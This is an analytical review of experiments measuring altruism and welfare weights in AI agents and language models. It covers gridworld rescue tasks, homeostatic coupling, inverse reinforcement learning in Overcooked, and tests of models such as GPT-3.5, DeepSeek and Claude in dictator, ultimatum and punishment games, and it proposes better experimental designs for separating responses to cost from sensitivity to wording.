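In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained agents to free a person trapped in a water vat. Each agent earns 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.01 per step. It also gets a reward for actions that improve the trapped person's prospects and a penalty for damaging its surroundings.

An agent without these additions still freed the person in 98.7 percent of episodes when the vat blocked its way, because smashing the vat opened a shortcut. In three other scenes, it freed the person in at most 3.5 percent of episodes. The full agent freed the person in at least 99.5 percent of episodes in all four scenes, so Tong and colleagues found no point at which it stopped helping. Their experiment barely tested for one, because a ten-step detour would have reduced the agent's reward by only a tenth of the goal's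 value and the map had 35 cells.

To test for habit, the experiments included an empty vat that blocked the direct route. The agent left the vat intact in 99.2 percent of episodes. The rates for each scene come from the end of training, so they don't show how a single agent responds to different costs or to an unfamiliar map.

An older method in the same comparison, Empathy DQN, rescued people close to the agent's shortest path but did poorly when the rescue required a detour. Tong and colleagues conclude that its empathy was too weak. An agent that gave modest weight to others' welfare would behave this way, but so would one that had learned to smash vats near its path. Testing one trained agent with several step costs on several maps would distinguish these explanations.

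### Predicting a partner and caring about it

A helper needs to know what its partner needs, but this knowledge doesn't give it a reason to help. Albarracin, Pae and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment*, separated the two in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their agents predict the partner's next move and score each action as

(1 − λ) × own payoff + λ × other's payoff.

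The welfare weight is λ/(1 − λ), as with Mao and colleagues' *β*. Agents that could predict their partners still did not cooperate when λ was 0. When both agents had the same λ, cooperation rose sharply but continuously as λ increased.

The payoffs stayed the same throughout, but the cost of helping relative to its benefit depends on what the partner does. Two cooperators get 3 points each and two defectors get 1 each, while a lone defector gets 5 and its partner 0. Cooperating with a cooperator therefore costs 2 points and gives the partner 3, a cost-to-benefit ratio of 0.67. Cooperating with a defector costs 1 point and gives the partner 4, a ratio of 0.25. In a single round, an agent with λ at 0.3 has a weight of 0.43, which lies between the two ratios, so it should cooperate with a partner it expects to defect and defect against one it expects to cooperate. Albarracin and colleagues did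 find that an agent with a much higher λ than its partner's was open to exploitation. Making the two ratios equal would show whether an agent was responding to the cost or to the partner's conduct.

### Coupling one agent's needs to another's

Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, drew the same distinction with agents that learn. Homeostasis is the regulation of internal conditions, such as energy, within a livable range. Each agent has a drive, a number that grows as its energy moves away from the desired level, and earns reward by reducing it. Homeostatic coupling adds the partner's drive to the helper's:

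total drive = own drive + 0.5 × partner's drive.

The coupling of 0.5 is a welfare weight measured in units of need. In the simplest task, the helper has food and at each step either eats it or passes it to a partner that has no other source. Yoshida and Man compared helpers that could see the partner's energy, helpers coupled to it, helpers with both features and helpers with neither. Only the coupled helpers learned to keep the partner fed. Those that could also see the partner's energy passed food more often when it was low, while the others passed food often regardless of the partner's energy, which an observer could mistake for habit.

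Yoshida and Man varied the partner's need and the helper's access to it. They didn't set out to vary the cost of helping, but it changes with the helper's own energy. By their formula, low energy adds about 2.94 to an agent's drive. A helper with high energy that passes its food has a 10 percent chance of dropping to low, an expected cost of 0.29. Feeding a hungry partner lowers the partner's drive by 2.94, so the ratio of cost to benefit is about 0.1. A hungry helper that passes its food stays hungry for another step, which raises the ratio to 1. Looking one step ahead, a helper that gives its partner's drive a weight of 0.5 should therefore feed a hungry partner when its own energy is high and eat when it is low. Yoshida and Man report passes by the partner's energy but not by the helper's, so it is unknown whether their agents did this.

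Yoshida and Man also tested helpers that saw only an outward "expression," five numbers that a fixed formula produces from the partner's energy. Each helper learned to decode its own energy from its own expressions and applied the same decoder to its partner's. In a small gridworld, coupled pairs that used the decoded energy both as an observation and in their drive survived for 2,812 steps on average. They survived for 1,182 steps with an untrained decoder and 342 without coupling. Yoshida and Man were surprised by how the pairs with an untrained decoder survived. Even random decoding may help because it gives a number that changes with the partner's energy.

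In this gridworld, the food was always at one end and the partner at the other, so a helper could have learned a fixed delivery route. A test to check for this would move the food and the partner, and separately change the energy used per step.

### A controller small enough to inspect

Sanyal (2026), in *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, rebuilt the experiment with a controller specified by hand, which can't have learned a shortcut because it isn't trained. The controller calculates its own distress as the shortfall from a target energy level, then adds the partner's distress multiplied by a coupling, λ. It predicts how each available plan would change its own internal state and picks the plan with the best score. The partner's welfare affects the score only through this coupling. Sanyal also let the episode continue if the partner ran out of energy, which removed one possible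 selfish reason to feed it.

In the one-step task, the helper starts with an energy of 0.55 and the partner with 0.20. By exact calculation, the best choice switches from eating to passing when λ reaches about 0.91. In the second task, the helper has to collect food at one end of a corridor and carry it to a partner at the other. The table compares the final energy levels, and its last column gives the helper's loss divided by the partner's gain.

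| Task | Helper, no help | Helper, helping | Partner, no help | Partner, helped | Price of giving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 1.00 |
| Corridor | 0.745 | 0.605 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.56 |

In the one-step task, an agent that weighed only final energies would switch at a weight of 1. The controller switches at a slightly lower weight, perhaps because its score also includes arousal, which passing reduces even without coupling.

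Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller. Turning the coupling off ended the help in both tasks, while a sham procedure that disabled nothing left it intact. In the shuffled-partner test, the coupling stayed on but received an incorrect value for the partner's energy, and the help disappeared again. This rules out that adding just any number to the calculation would have produced help. It would also be useful to test the reverse error, by giving the controller a signal indicating starvation when the partner is well fed. The controller should then give away food that the partner doesn't need.

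Seeing the partner's energy without coupling had no effect, but this was inevitable because the controller can't use the information when λ is 0. Sanyal acknowledges this and doesn't claim that observation could never lead to help in a richer system.

A sweep of the corridor task comes closest to testing how agents respond to the cost of helping. It covers five couplings from 0 to 1 and three levels of metabolic load, which determines how quickly the agents use energy. Under low load, agents began helping at a coupling of 0.25 and continued up to 1, where the helper's own energy loss rose sharply. Under medium and high load, agents did not help at any tested coupling.

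This result does not establish a break point. Fetching and delivering the food takes about nine steps, and under a higher load a delivery may come too late to save the partner. Sanyal calls the result a feasibility boundary. Load also changes how much energy food provides, so the helper's loss and the partner's gain change at the same time. Suppose, as an invented example, that a higher load doubled the helper's loss in the corridor from 0.14 to 0.28 and reduced the partner's gain from 0.25 to 0.10. The ratio of loss to gain would rise from 0.56 to 2.8, far above the largest coupling in the sweep. The helper would then refuse because of this higher ratio, even though it could complete the delivery.

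An experimenter could separate these cases by forcing the controller to make the delivery and checking whether the partner recovers. If the partner recovers, couplings above 1 should eventually produce help. The ability control, in which the helper itself receives the benefit at the far end, would test whether the planner can find the route under that load.

The switch at λ = 0.91 comes from varying the weight λ at a fixed cost. Finding a break point requires varying the cost at a fixed weight, which Sanyal's exact solver could do by holding λ at 0.95 and changing how much energy the helper gives up. Because the controller is deterministic, and 64 repeated runs of each condition were identical, even one reversal would be informative. The layout could still matter, because the planner looks only ten steps ahead. In a slightly longer corridor, the delivery would be beyond that range, and the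 helper would stop helping however large λ was.

### Learning from people who share

Inverse reinforcement learning takes examples of what people did and looks for a reward function that would make those actions good choices. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 300 people playing a simplified version of the cooking game Overcooked. Each participant made onion soup on one side of a kitchen. The cook on the other side, secretly a computer program, had to walk farther for onions, and the participant could help by leaving one on a bridge between the two sides. Sharing took time away from the participant's own soup and so lowered their score, but their pay was fixed.

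In the first round, participants who identified as Latino shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and those who identified as White shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues learned a reward function from each group. To compare the two functions, they divided the average reward along a path that ends in sharing by the average along a path that ends in cooking. This sharing ratio was higher for the function learned from Latino participants.

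They then applied both functions, without further training, to six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two, and about the same number in one. The function learned from Latino participants had the higher ratio in all six, so the difference between the groups generalized. Both functions had relatively high ratios in the three kitchens where sharing took fewer steps.

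The ratio measures average reward per step along a path, not how often an agent shares, so it may not show a response to cost. In a simplified case where only putting down the onion earns a reward, doubling the walk to the bridge halves the average, even if the reward for sharing is unchanged. Also, 14 of the reward function's 18 inputs describe where the player is or which way they are facing. The function could have learned to reward standing near the bridge, an error similar to those in the experiments on goal misgeneralization.

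The new kitchens changed the layout and the effort of sharing at the same time. To separate their effects, an experimenter could block the direct route to the bridge with a counter, which lengthens the walk without moving the bridge. Other kitchens could move the bridge but keep the number of extra steps the same. The experimenter would then count the onions shared.

Oliveira and colleagues also applied the learned values to a different task, where an agent with a larger income could keep its money or donate one unit at each step. The agent got a reward of 1 for having any money, plus 0.27 or 0.08, depending on the group, if the other agent had any. The agent with the larger weight donated more often. In sample episodes, agents tended to give more when they had more money and the other had run out. Agents that respond to cost would be expected to do this, because giving away one unit of many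 hardly raises the risk of going broke. But Oliveira and colleagues matched onions to money by hand and trained new policies for the task, so only the weights carried over, not the behavior.

### Separating motives by changing partners

An inferred weight is misleading if the algorithm is wrong about what the helper wants for itself. Suppose a chef keeps filling the pot while working with someone who likes to see soup cooking. The chef may be helping, or may just enjoy cooking. *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) addresses this problem by observing each agent with different partners. If a new partner cares only about deliveries, a helpful chef should put more effort into deliveries, while one who enjoys cooking should keep filling the pot.

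One model assumes that each agent maximizes its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others. With two agents, λ is the welfare weight. If each agent appears in two groups, and the groups create sufficiently different situations, an observer can provably determine λ exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that agents know one another's rewards and have the same λ toward everyone.

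Villin and Dimitrakakis tested this on simulated agents whose true values they knew. In random three-player games, their best method had an error in λ of 0.352 with one group and 0.024 with several, using the same total amount of data, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. Another method's error fell only from 0.059 to 0.040.

Villin and Dimitrakakis also simulated a kitchen in which three chefs worked two at a time. All the chefs were selfish or slightly spiteful, with λ between −0.25 and 0. The researchers inferred each chef's rewards from its behavior, then built artificial partners with levels of altruism that no chef had shown. They compared how well a chef did with such a partner and with one given the chef's true rewards. The error was 0.025 when they had observed all three pairs and 0.330 when they had observed only one. With a competing method, raising the partner's intended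 altruism did not help the chef and sometimes hurt, because the method had inferred the chef's rewards incorrectly.

Of these studies, only this one checks the size of an agent's concern for others against a known correct answer. Its method could also help estimate the cost of helping, which is the loss in the helper's own reward. An experimenter who doesn't know that reward can't calculate the cost from a map, but could estimate it by watching the helper with several partners.

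This experiment varied the partners and the level of altruism but kept the same kitchen. A further test would vary both the kitchen layout and how much a chef gives up by helping. It would estimate the chef's altruism weight in one kitchen, use it to predict the point at which the chef stops helping in others, and check the prediction. If the same chef seemed to have a weight of 0.7 in one kitchen and 0.3 in another, the estimate would partly reflect the layout.

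## Language models that give or punish at a price

An agent trained in a simulated world usually has a reward formula, and an experimenter can compare its choices with the weight that formula gives to another agent's payoff. Developers of language models normally don't specify such a weight, so researchers have to use a model's answers to prompts to infer how much it values another person's payoff. The money in those prompts is nearly always imaginary, so a stated cost may not be a loss to the model.

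### Dividing 100 points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023) ran an early GARP test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which then powered ChatGPT, in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*. They told the model to act as a human decision maker and gave it 25 budgets of 100 points, each to spend on two goods with different prices. In the social version, the goods were payoffs for the model and for a randomly chosen stranger. In the other versions, the goods were two risky investments, money today and money in a month, or meat and tomatoes. The model went through each set of 25 budgets 100 times. For comparison, 347 American adults did the same tasks.

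In the social version, 81 of the 100 runs had no GARP violations, compared with 89 to 95 in the other three. The average CCEI was 0.997 for the model and 0.967 for people. Since the 81 runs without violations all scored 1, the other 19 must have averaged about 0.98, so their violations were small. The test was demanding, because 99.9 percent of simulated random choosers violated GARP.

GPT-3.5 also followed prices more closely than people did. For each run, Chen and colleagues correlated the ratio of the two payoffs with the ratio of their prices. A correlation of −1 means that whenever one payoff became relatively more expensive, the model bought relatively less of it. In the social version, the correlation averaged −0.951 for the model and −0.681 for people.

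This correlation can mislead, like an elasticity of −1, because a model that always spent 50 points on each payoff would also score exactly −1. The fitted utility function is better evidence. Its ρ would be 0 for an agent that ignored prices in this way, but it was 0.52 for the model and 0.33 for people. The selfishness parameter *a* was 0.512 for the model and 0.735 for people. The table shows the share of points that an agent with each fitted function would give away.

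| Price of giving | GPT-3.5 Turbo | People |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66% | 23% |
| 1 | 48% | 18% |
| 2 | 30% | 13% |

The model gives more than people do at each price, and its giving falls faster as the price rises. But the 100 runs are repeated samples from one system, and they varied much less than people did. Telling the model to answer as a woman, an elderly person or someone with only elementary schooling made no significant difference.

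### The same budgets in other formats

Two format changes removed much of this consistency. In one, Chen and colleagues restated prices from "1 point = X units" to "Y points = 1 unit" and left the budgets unchanged. The average CCEI in the social version fell to 0.698, and the price correlation rose to +0.267, so the model tended to buy relatively more of whichever payoff cost more. In the other three versions, the CCEI fell only to about 0.9. People's consistency also fell, but by a smaller amount.

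Chen and colleagues suggest that the model may default to an even split when a task is unfamiliar, because phrases like "50-50 split" are common in its training text. This can't be the whole explanation, because a model that split the points evenly every time would pass GARP. The model may also have misread some of the prices, treating the more expensive payoff as the cheaper one. An experimenter could check this by asking the model to calculate both payoffs before it chooses.

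In the other format, the model picked from 11 options on each budget line instead of choosing any division. In the social version, its CCEI was 0.871 and its price correlation was −0.519, and it chose the ends of the line more often. The format may explain part of the drop in CCEI, since an agent with stable preferences can violate GARP when its preferred bundles are missing.

GPT-3.5 would appear to have well-behaved preferences about giving if tested only in the original format, but hardly any if tested only with the reworded prices. The model's role stayed the same, as Andrews recommends, so the role can't explain the difference.

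These results are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-3.5 is several generations old. Nobody knows whether newer training methods make a model's choices more or less consistent, because as of March 2026 *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* had found no GARP tests of models trained with those methods.

Reasoning before answering seems to make models' choices more consistent in general. In *Sparks of Rationality*, Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on four axioms of rational choice, including transitivity, which requires an agent that prefers A to B and B to C to prefer A to C. Models that wrote out their reasoning first satisfied the axioms more often, and steering them toward an emotion lowered their scores slightly. Economists use these axioms mainly for choices between gambles, so a model that satisfies them may still be inconsistent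 in how it gives to others.

### Punishing at a cost

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the largest experiments to vary the cost of a moral act for language models, in this case punishment. In its game, a bystander watches one person divide 30 points with another. The bystander has 10 points and can reduce the divider's earnings to zero at a cost that varies from 0 to 9 points. In all, 1,159 adults and 4,068 model agents made 796,100 decisions. Each agent was a copy of GPT-3.5 Turbo, DeepSeek-V3, o3-mini or DeepSeek-R1 with an assigned persona. The last two are reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer.

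Punishing takes points from the bystander and the divider and gives none to the victim, so an agent that cared only about payoffs and gave everyone a positive welfare weight would never punish. The experiment therefore can't measure a welfare weight, but it can show whether a model becomes less willing to enforce fairness as doing so takes more of its own points.

People punished less as the cost rose and more as the division became more unfair. The models punished much more often than people, with odds about 12 times as high for o3-mini, 35 times for GPT-3.5 and 45 times for DeepSeek-R1. The models' rate of punishment jumped when the division went from 15–15 to 16–14, then changed little as the division became more unfair. Their choices also depended less on the cost than people's did.

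Liu and colleagues trained a program to predict each decision from the fairness of the division, the cost and the participant's reported emotions. They then calculated how much each input contributed to the predictions. Cost accounted for about 31 percent of the total contribution for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the four models. GPT-3.5 responded in the wrong direction, punishing more when punishment cost more. The reasoning models were more sensitive to cost than the other two models and closer to people.

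GPT-3.5 responded to price in the right direction when it divided points with a stranger, but a correct response in one task is weak evidence that a model will respond correctly in another.

The models' weak response to cost could partly reflect a higher break point, since the bystander never had to pay more than 9 points. Liu and colleagues used regressions that allow for such differences in level and still found a generally weaker response in the models. But slopes are hard to estimate for an agent that almost always punishes, so a test with higher costs would be more convincing.

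Asking about emotion also affected the result. In the main study, people and models rated their feelings after seeing the division and again after deciding. When Liu and colleagues removed these ratings, both groups punished less, and the drop was larger for three of the four models than for people. The ratings also made participants less sensitive to cost. They acted much like a layout cue, since they changed neither the cost nor the effect of punishing.

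### Larger pots

In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) varied the amount at stake but not the price of giving. They had ten models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1, divide pots of 20 to 200,000 rupees, and each rupee given always cost the giver one rupee. Each model answered every version 150 times, sometimes in a dictator game and sometimes in an ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer.

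A self-interested proposer should offer at least as much in the ultimatum game, where the other player can reject the offer, as in a game where nobody can. Five models offered more in the ultimatum game, but the other five gave more when nobody could reject the offer. In an earlier experiment in India, which used the same instructions for the ultimatum game, people offered a smaller share as the pot grew. Only Gemini 1.5 Pro's share also fell steadily, while the other nine models' shares stayed roughly flat or went up and down. Average ultimatum offers ranged from 2 percent of the pot for Gemini 1.5 Pro to 45 percent for GPT-5.1, compared with 19 percent for people.

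These offers are a poor measure of altruism because they reflect both generosity and fear of rejection. The dictator game removes that fear, but its instructions included the statement that a proposer "should offer the minimum possible amount." The experimenters in India had used similar wording to encourage low offers. DeepSeek-R1 gave almost nothing in the dictator game, perhaps because it followed this advice.

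The experiment also can't detect inconsistent giving, because choices from parallel budgets never violate GARP. Its results are about income, not price.

Other details of the prompts affected the offers. Nine of the ten models offered less in the ultimatum game when Polachek and colleagues told the models they already had 493 rupees, although neither the pot nor the rules had changed. Wealth had no significant effect on people's offers in the earlier experiment. Seven of the models offered more when a second sentence reminded them to respond as a human would.

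Incentives inside a task can change what models do. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, models that had withheld information even though sharing it was free began to cooperate when they received a tiny reward for it. They could therefore respond to payoffs, but helping for a reward is not a sacrifice. In *The Helpful Agent Problem*, Choudhury, Sarker and Zilberstein (2026) found that agents gave less unrequested help when they had fewer turns of their own, and that the help returned when the researchers told them to help.

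### A gift or a currency trade

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) tested ten models whose weights are public. In their version of the dictator game, player A offers a share of a pot to player B. If B refuses, A keeps everything, so A has no selfish reason to offer anything. Most models still offered close to half, whatever the size of the pot. The exceptions were Gemma 3, which never offered anything, and Llama 4 Maverick, which usually offered little.

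Some models' offers depended on the role they were given. As an adviser to player A, Mistral Small 3.2 recommended offering about 6 percent. When it played player A in a third-person description, it offered about 51 percent. The payoffs were the same, though an adviser may reasonably see its job as protecting the interests of the person it advises.

Cook and colleagues measured how much the models disliked inequality using the same kind of penalty for being ahead that Mao and colleagues wrote as *β*. If player A offers a share *p*, it keeps 1 − *p* and is ahead by 1 − 2*p*, so the value of the offer is (1 − *β*) + (2*β* − 1)*p*. The best offer is zero when *β* is below 0.5 and half when *β* is above 0.5, because the value then rises with the offer until the players are even, and a separate penalty for being behind applies beyond that point. An offer of exactly half therefore shows only that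 *β* is at least 0.5.

Cook and colleagues estimated *β* at between about 1.5 and 3.7 for eight of the nine models they could fit, and cite an estimate of about 0.4 for people. Taken literally, a *β* above 1 means that a model would throw away its own money to be less far ahead, even if the other player gained nothing, but no one offered the models that choice. The estimates are this high because they depend on how closely the offers cluster around half and on the assumed form of the random noise.

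Varying the price of giving would measure *β* more directly. An agent that is ahead gives when *β* is greater than price / (1 + price). This threshold is 0.25 at a price of 1/3, 0.5 at 1 and 0.75 at 3. A model that gave at a price of 1 but not at 3 would have a *β* between 0.5 and 0.75.

Cook and colleagues then described the same payoffs as a currency trade. A trader holds a position worth $100,000 and can offer it to an "institutional buyer" at a discount *p*. If the buyer accepts, the trader receives (1 − *p*) × $100,000. If the buyer refuses, the trader sells at the full market price. As in the dictator game, the decision maker earns most by choosing a *p* of zero. Offers generally fell toward zero, and both Llama 4 models offered zero. However, Phi 4 still offered about half in another version about exchanging currency.

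The new description also changes the situation. The recipient is now a financial institution instead of another player, and it may have little need for the money. The position already belongs to the trader, whereas the players in the original game have a pot that they "must divide." A trader's job is to get a good price, perhaps on behalf of an employer or client. Cook and colleagues acknowledge that their alternative descriptions increase the social distance between the two parties, which also makes people less generous. A model with a stable concern for people in need could therefore offer half to another player and nothing to a financial institution.

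Some evidence suggests that the recipient's identity isn't the whole explanation. The "best friend" variation of the currency-exchange prompts had no detectable effect on the offers. Phrases such as "market rates" may matter more than who the trading partner is.

An experimenter could separate these explanations by varying the recipient and the wording independently. In two prompts, a player would share a pot with either a stranger or an investment bank. In two others, a trader would sell at a discount to either the stranger or the bank. All four should state what each side gains, since a discount may not look like a gift. If offers fell only when the bank was the recipient, the model could be responding to need. If they fell whenever the prompt described a trade, the model would be responding to the wording or the trader's role. Having the trader use its own money, with no employer or client,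 would help separate the effect of the wording from that of the role.

The models' familiarity with economics may also affect their offers. Phi 4's justification for offering 40 percent was that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 percent. This is a good reason in an ultimatum game, but in this dictator game player A loses nothing if B refuses. The model seems to have applied findings about the ultimatum game to the dictator game. Cook and colleagues report that the trading description worked partly by directing models away from the economics literature on such games.

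### Bitcoin and BTC

Smaller changes can affect offers even when the recipient stays the same. Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025), in *Benevolent Dictators?*, asked eight models to divide something with another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times. They then varied the amount, the unit and the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before the user's request.

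Most models usually kept half, but some were more consistent than others. DeepSeek and Claude stayed close to an even split in nearly every condition. Gemini gave away much more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin," two names for the same currency. It also tended to give a larger share of larger amounts, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Short system prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant." made little difference. DeepSeek's much longer system prompt made several models more generous, including some from other companies.

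The Bitcoin result is easier to interpret than the currency trade, because the name of the unit can't change anyone's need or responsibility. But the stable models may not have been weighing costs against benefits. Einwiller and colleagues never changed the price of giving, so a model that always answered "half" would have looked just as stable.

A model's assigned personality can also affect its apparent concern for others. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) reports on 800 agents built on Llama 3.3 70B, which made decisions in pairs. Each agent had a persona with a particular attitude to risk. The average fitted weight on the partner's payoff was 0.21, compared with 0.34 for people. The average was 0.31 in pairs of risk-seeking agents and 0.00 when a risk-seeking agent had a risk-neutral partner. The personas described attitudes to risk, not to other people. They may have changed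 how much the agents cared about their partners, or the differences in fitted weight may reflect differences in risk-taking rather than concern.

### Looking inside the model

Outputs alone may not show why a model gives half. *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* looks for the cause inside Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. A feature often corresponds to a recognizable idea, such as splitting something equally.

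With a neutral prompt, the model gave away 46.4 percent of its money. Calling it a "generous" decision maker raised this to 49.1 percent, and calling it "selfish" lowered it to 22.1 percent. The researchers selected the 2,048 features whose activity differed most consistently between the generous and selfish prompts. They then kept the generous prompt but set some of these features to their values under the selfish prompt.

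The effect came mainly from features that are more active on problems requiring several steps of reasoning than on quick judgments. Changing these features reduced giving by 10.3 percentage points, compared with 1.0 point for features associated with quick judgments and 0.6 for a random set of the remaining features. The reasoning-related features therefore help cause the model's giving.

The researchers also combined the differences into a single adjustment to add to the model's activity under a neutral prompt. Adding it moved the model toward an even split, and subtracting it moved the model toward giving nothing. It also worked in other games. In a trust game, where a player decides how much to invest with someone who may return part of the gain, the average investment rose from 16.4 to 43.2 percent with the adjustment and fell to 2.8 percent with its reverse. The adjustment barely changed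 the answers to three arithmetic puzzles, so it didn't just raise or lower every number the model gave.

Some of these tests changed the price of giving. In one, the recipient got $4 for each dollar the model gave up, and in another only 25 cents. The adjustment increased giving in both cases. This shows that the adjustment affects how much the model gives, but it doesn't show how the model responds to price. Three rules can all lead to an even split at a price of 1, and the next table shows how they differ at these other prices.

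| Rule for dividing $100 | Given when the recipient gets $4 per dollar | Given at $1 per dollar | Given at 25 cents per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equalize the two payoffs | $20 | $50 | $80 |
| Always give half the money | $50 | $50 | $50 |
| Maximize the total payoff | $100 | any amount | $0 |

Interventions on features could also show whether a model uses the price. An experimenter would change only the price in the prompt and record which features change. If the change in giving depends on those features, restoring their earlier values should remove it. Repeating this with "BTC" in place of "Bitcoin" would show whether the currency's name affects giving through the same features.

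### Training a model to respond to payoffs

GPT-4o tends to cooperate in economic games whatever the payoffs. Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, tried to correct this through training. They solved games such as the prisoner's dilemma for two utility functions, then trained one copy of GPT-4o on each set of solutions and the reasoning behind them. One copy learned to maximize its own payoff, and the other learned a rule economists call *homo moralis*, which weighs both self-interest and what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

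An agent that follows the second rule still responds to the cost of cooperating. Take a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each and a lone defector gets 5. Suppose the agent expects its partner to cooperate, but puts a weight *k* on the outcome if both players made the same choice. Cooperating is then worth 3, and defecting is worth 5(1 − *k*) + *k*, or 5 − 4*k*, so the agent cooperates if *k* is above 0.5. If a lone defector gets 9 points instead, defecting is worth 9 − 8*k*, and the agent cooperates only if *k* is above 0.75.

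This calculation doesn't include the partner's payoff. An experimenter could fit a welfare weight to the agent's choices, but the weight would not predict the agent's choices if the partner's payoff changed while the agent's stayed the same. This is another reason to vary the partner's gain as well as the helper's cost.

After training, both copies behaved more consistently with their intended preferences than the original GPT-4o did. Lu and colleagues also tested them outside the games, using a dilemma about driverless cars. Both copies approved of cars that save as many people as possible. The self-interested copy became less willing to buy such a car when its own family would be at risk, while the *homo moralis* copy remained equally willing. The original GPT-4o put others ahead of itself even when its own life was at stake.

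In another test, the models set prices for two competing sellers. Some prompts implicitly encouraged the sellers to keep prices high, and others emphasized competition. Prices differed most between the two kinds of prompt for the original GPT-4o and least for the *homo moralis* copy. Training on payoffs may have made the models less sensitive to wording, although *homo moralis* preferences might favor low prices under either prompt.

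This training shows that developers can make a model respond to payoffs in a chosen way. They can also check whether the response is the right size, because they know which utility function they taught. This is impossible for an ordinary model, which has no stated target. The check should use games and prices the model was not trained on.

### Which questions these experiments answer

The next table sorts the main experiments by the four questions.

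| Experiment | Are the choices consistent? | Do they respond to cost? | Is the response the right size? | Do irrelevant features matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 divides 100 points | Yes in the original format, much less in others | Yes in the original format | Larger than people's, but no target exists | Yes, the way of stating prices |
| Punishing unfair dividers | Not tested with GARP | Less than people, and GPT-3.5 in the wrong direction | No target exists | Yes, questions about emotion |
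| Ten models and larger pots | Cannot be tested at one price | Price never varied | Not tested | Possibly, a reminder to act human |
| Gift or currency trade | Cannot be tested at one price | Price never varied | Not tested | Unclear, because the recipient changed too |
| Changes of unit and system prompt | Cannot be tested at one price | Price never varied | Not tested | Yes, "BTC" and "Bitcoin" |
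| Features inside Llama | Not tested with GARP | Some tests changed the price, but to study steering | Not tested | Not tested separately |
| GPT-4o trained on payoffs | Not tested with GARP | Yes, after training | Closer to the trained preferences | Possibly less after training |

The evidence is strongest on irrelevant features, partly because rewording a prompt is easy, and weaker on cost, because most of the experiments kept the price of giving at 1.

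None of these experiments tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models in the table are GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The work on internal features and the study of paired agents date from October and November 2026, but both used older Llama models. Cassel and colleagues' curve is for a more recent model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it measures willingness to interrupt an abusive conversation, not to give up money.

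Repeating the 2023 test on a current model would take only 100 prompts, combining 25 budgets, two ways of stating the price and two kinds of recipient. The experimenter could compute the CCEI within each of the four versions and compare the fitted *a* and ρ across them. The value of *a* might reasonably differ between a needy stranger and a bank, but it should not differ between "1 point = X units" and "Y points = 1 unit".
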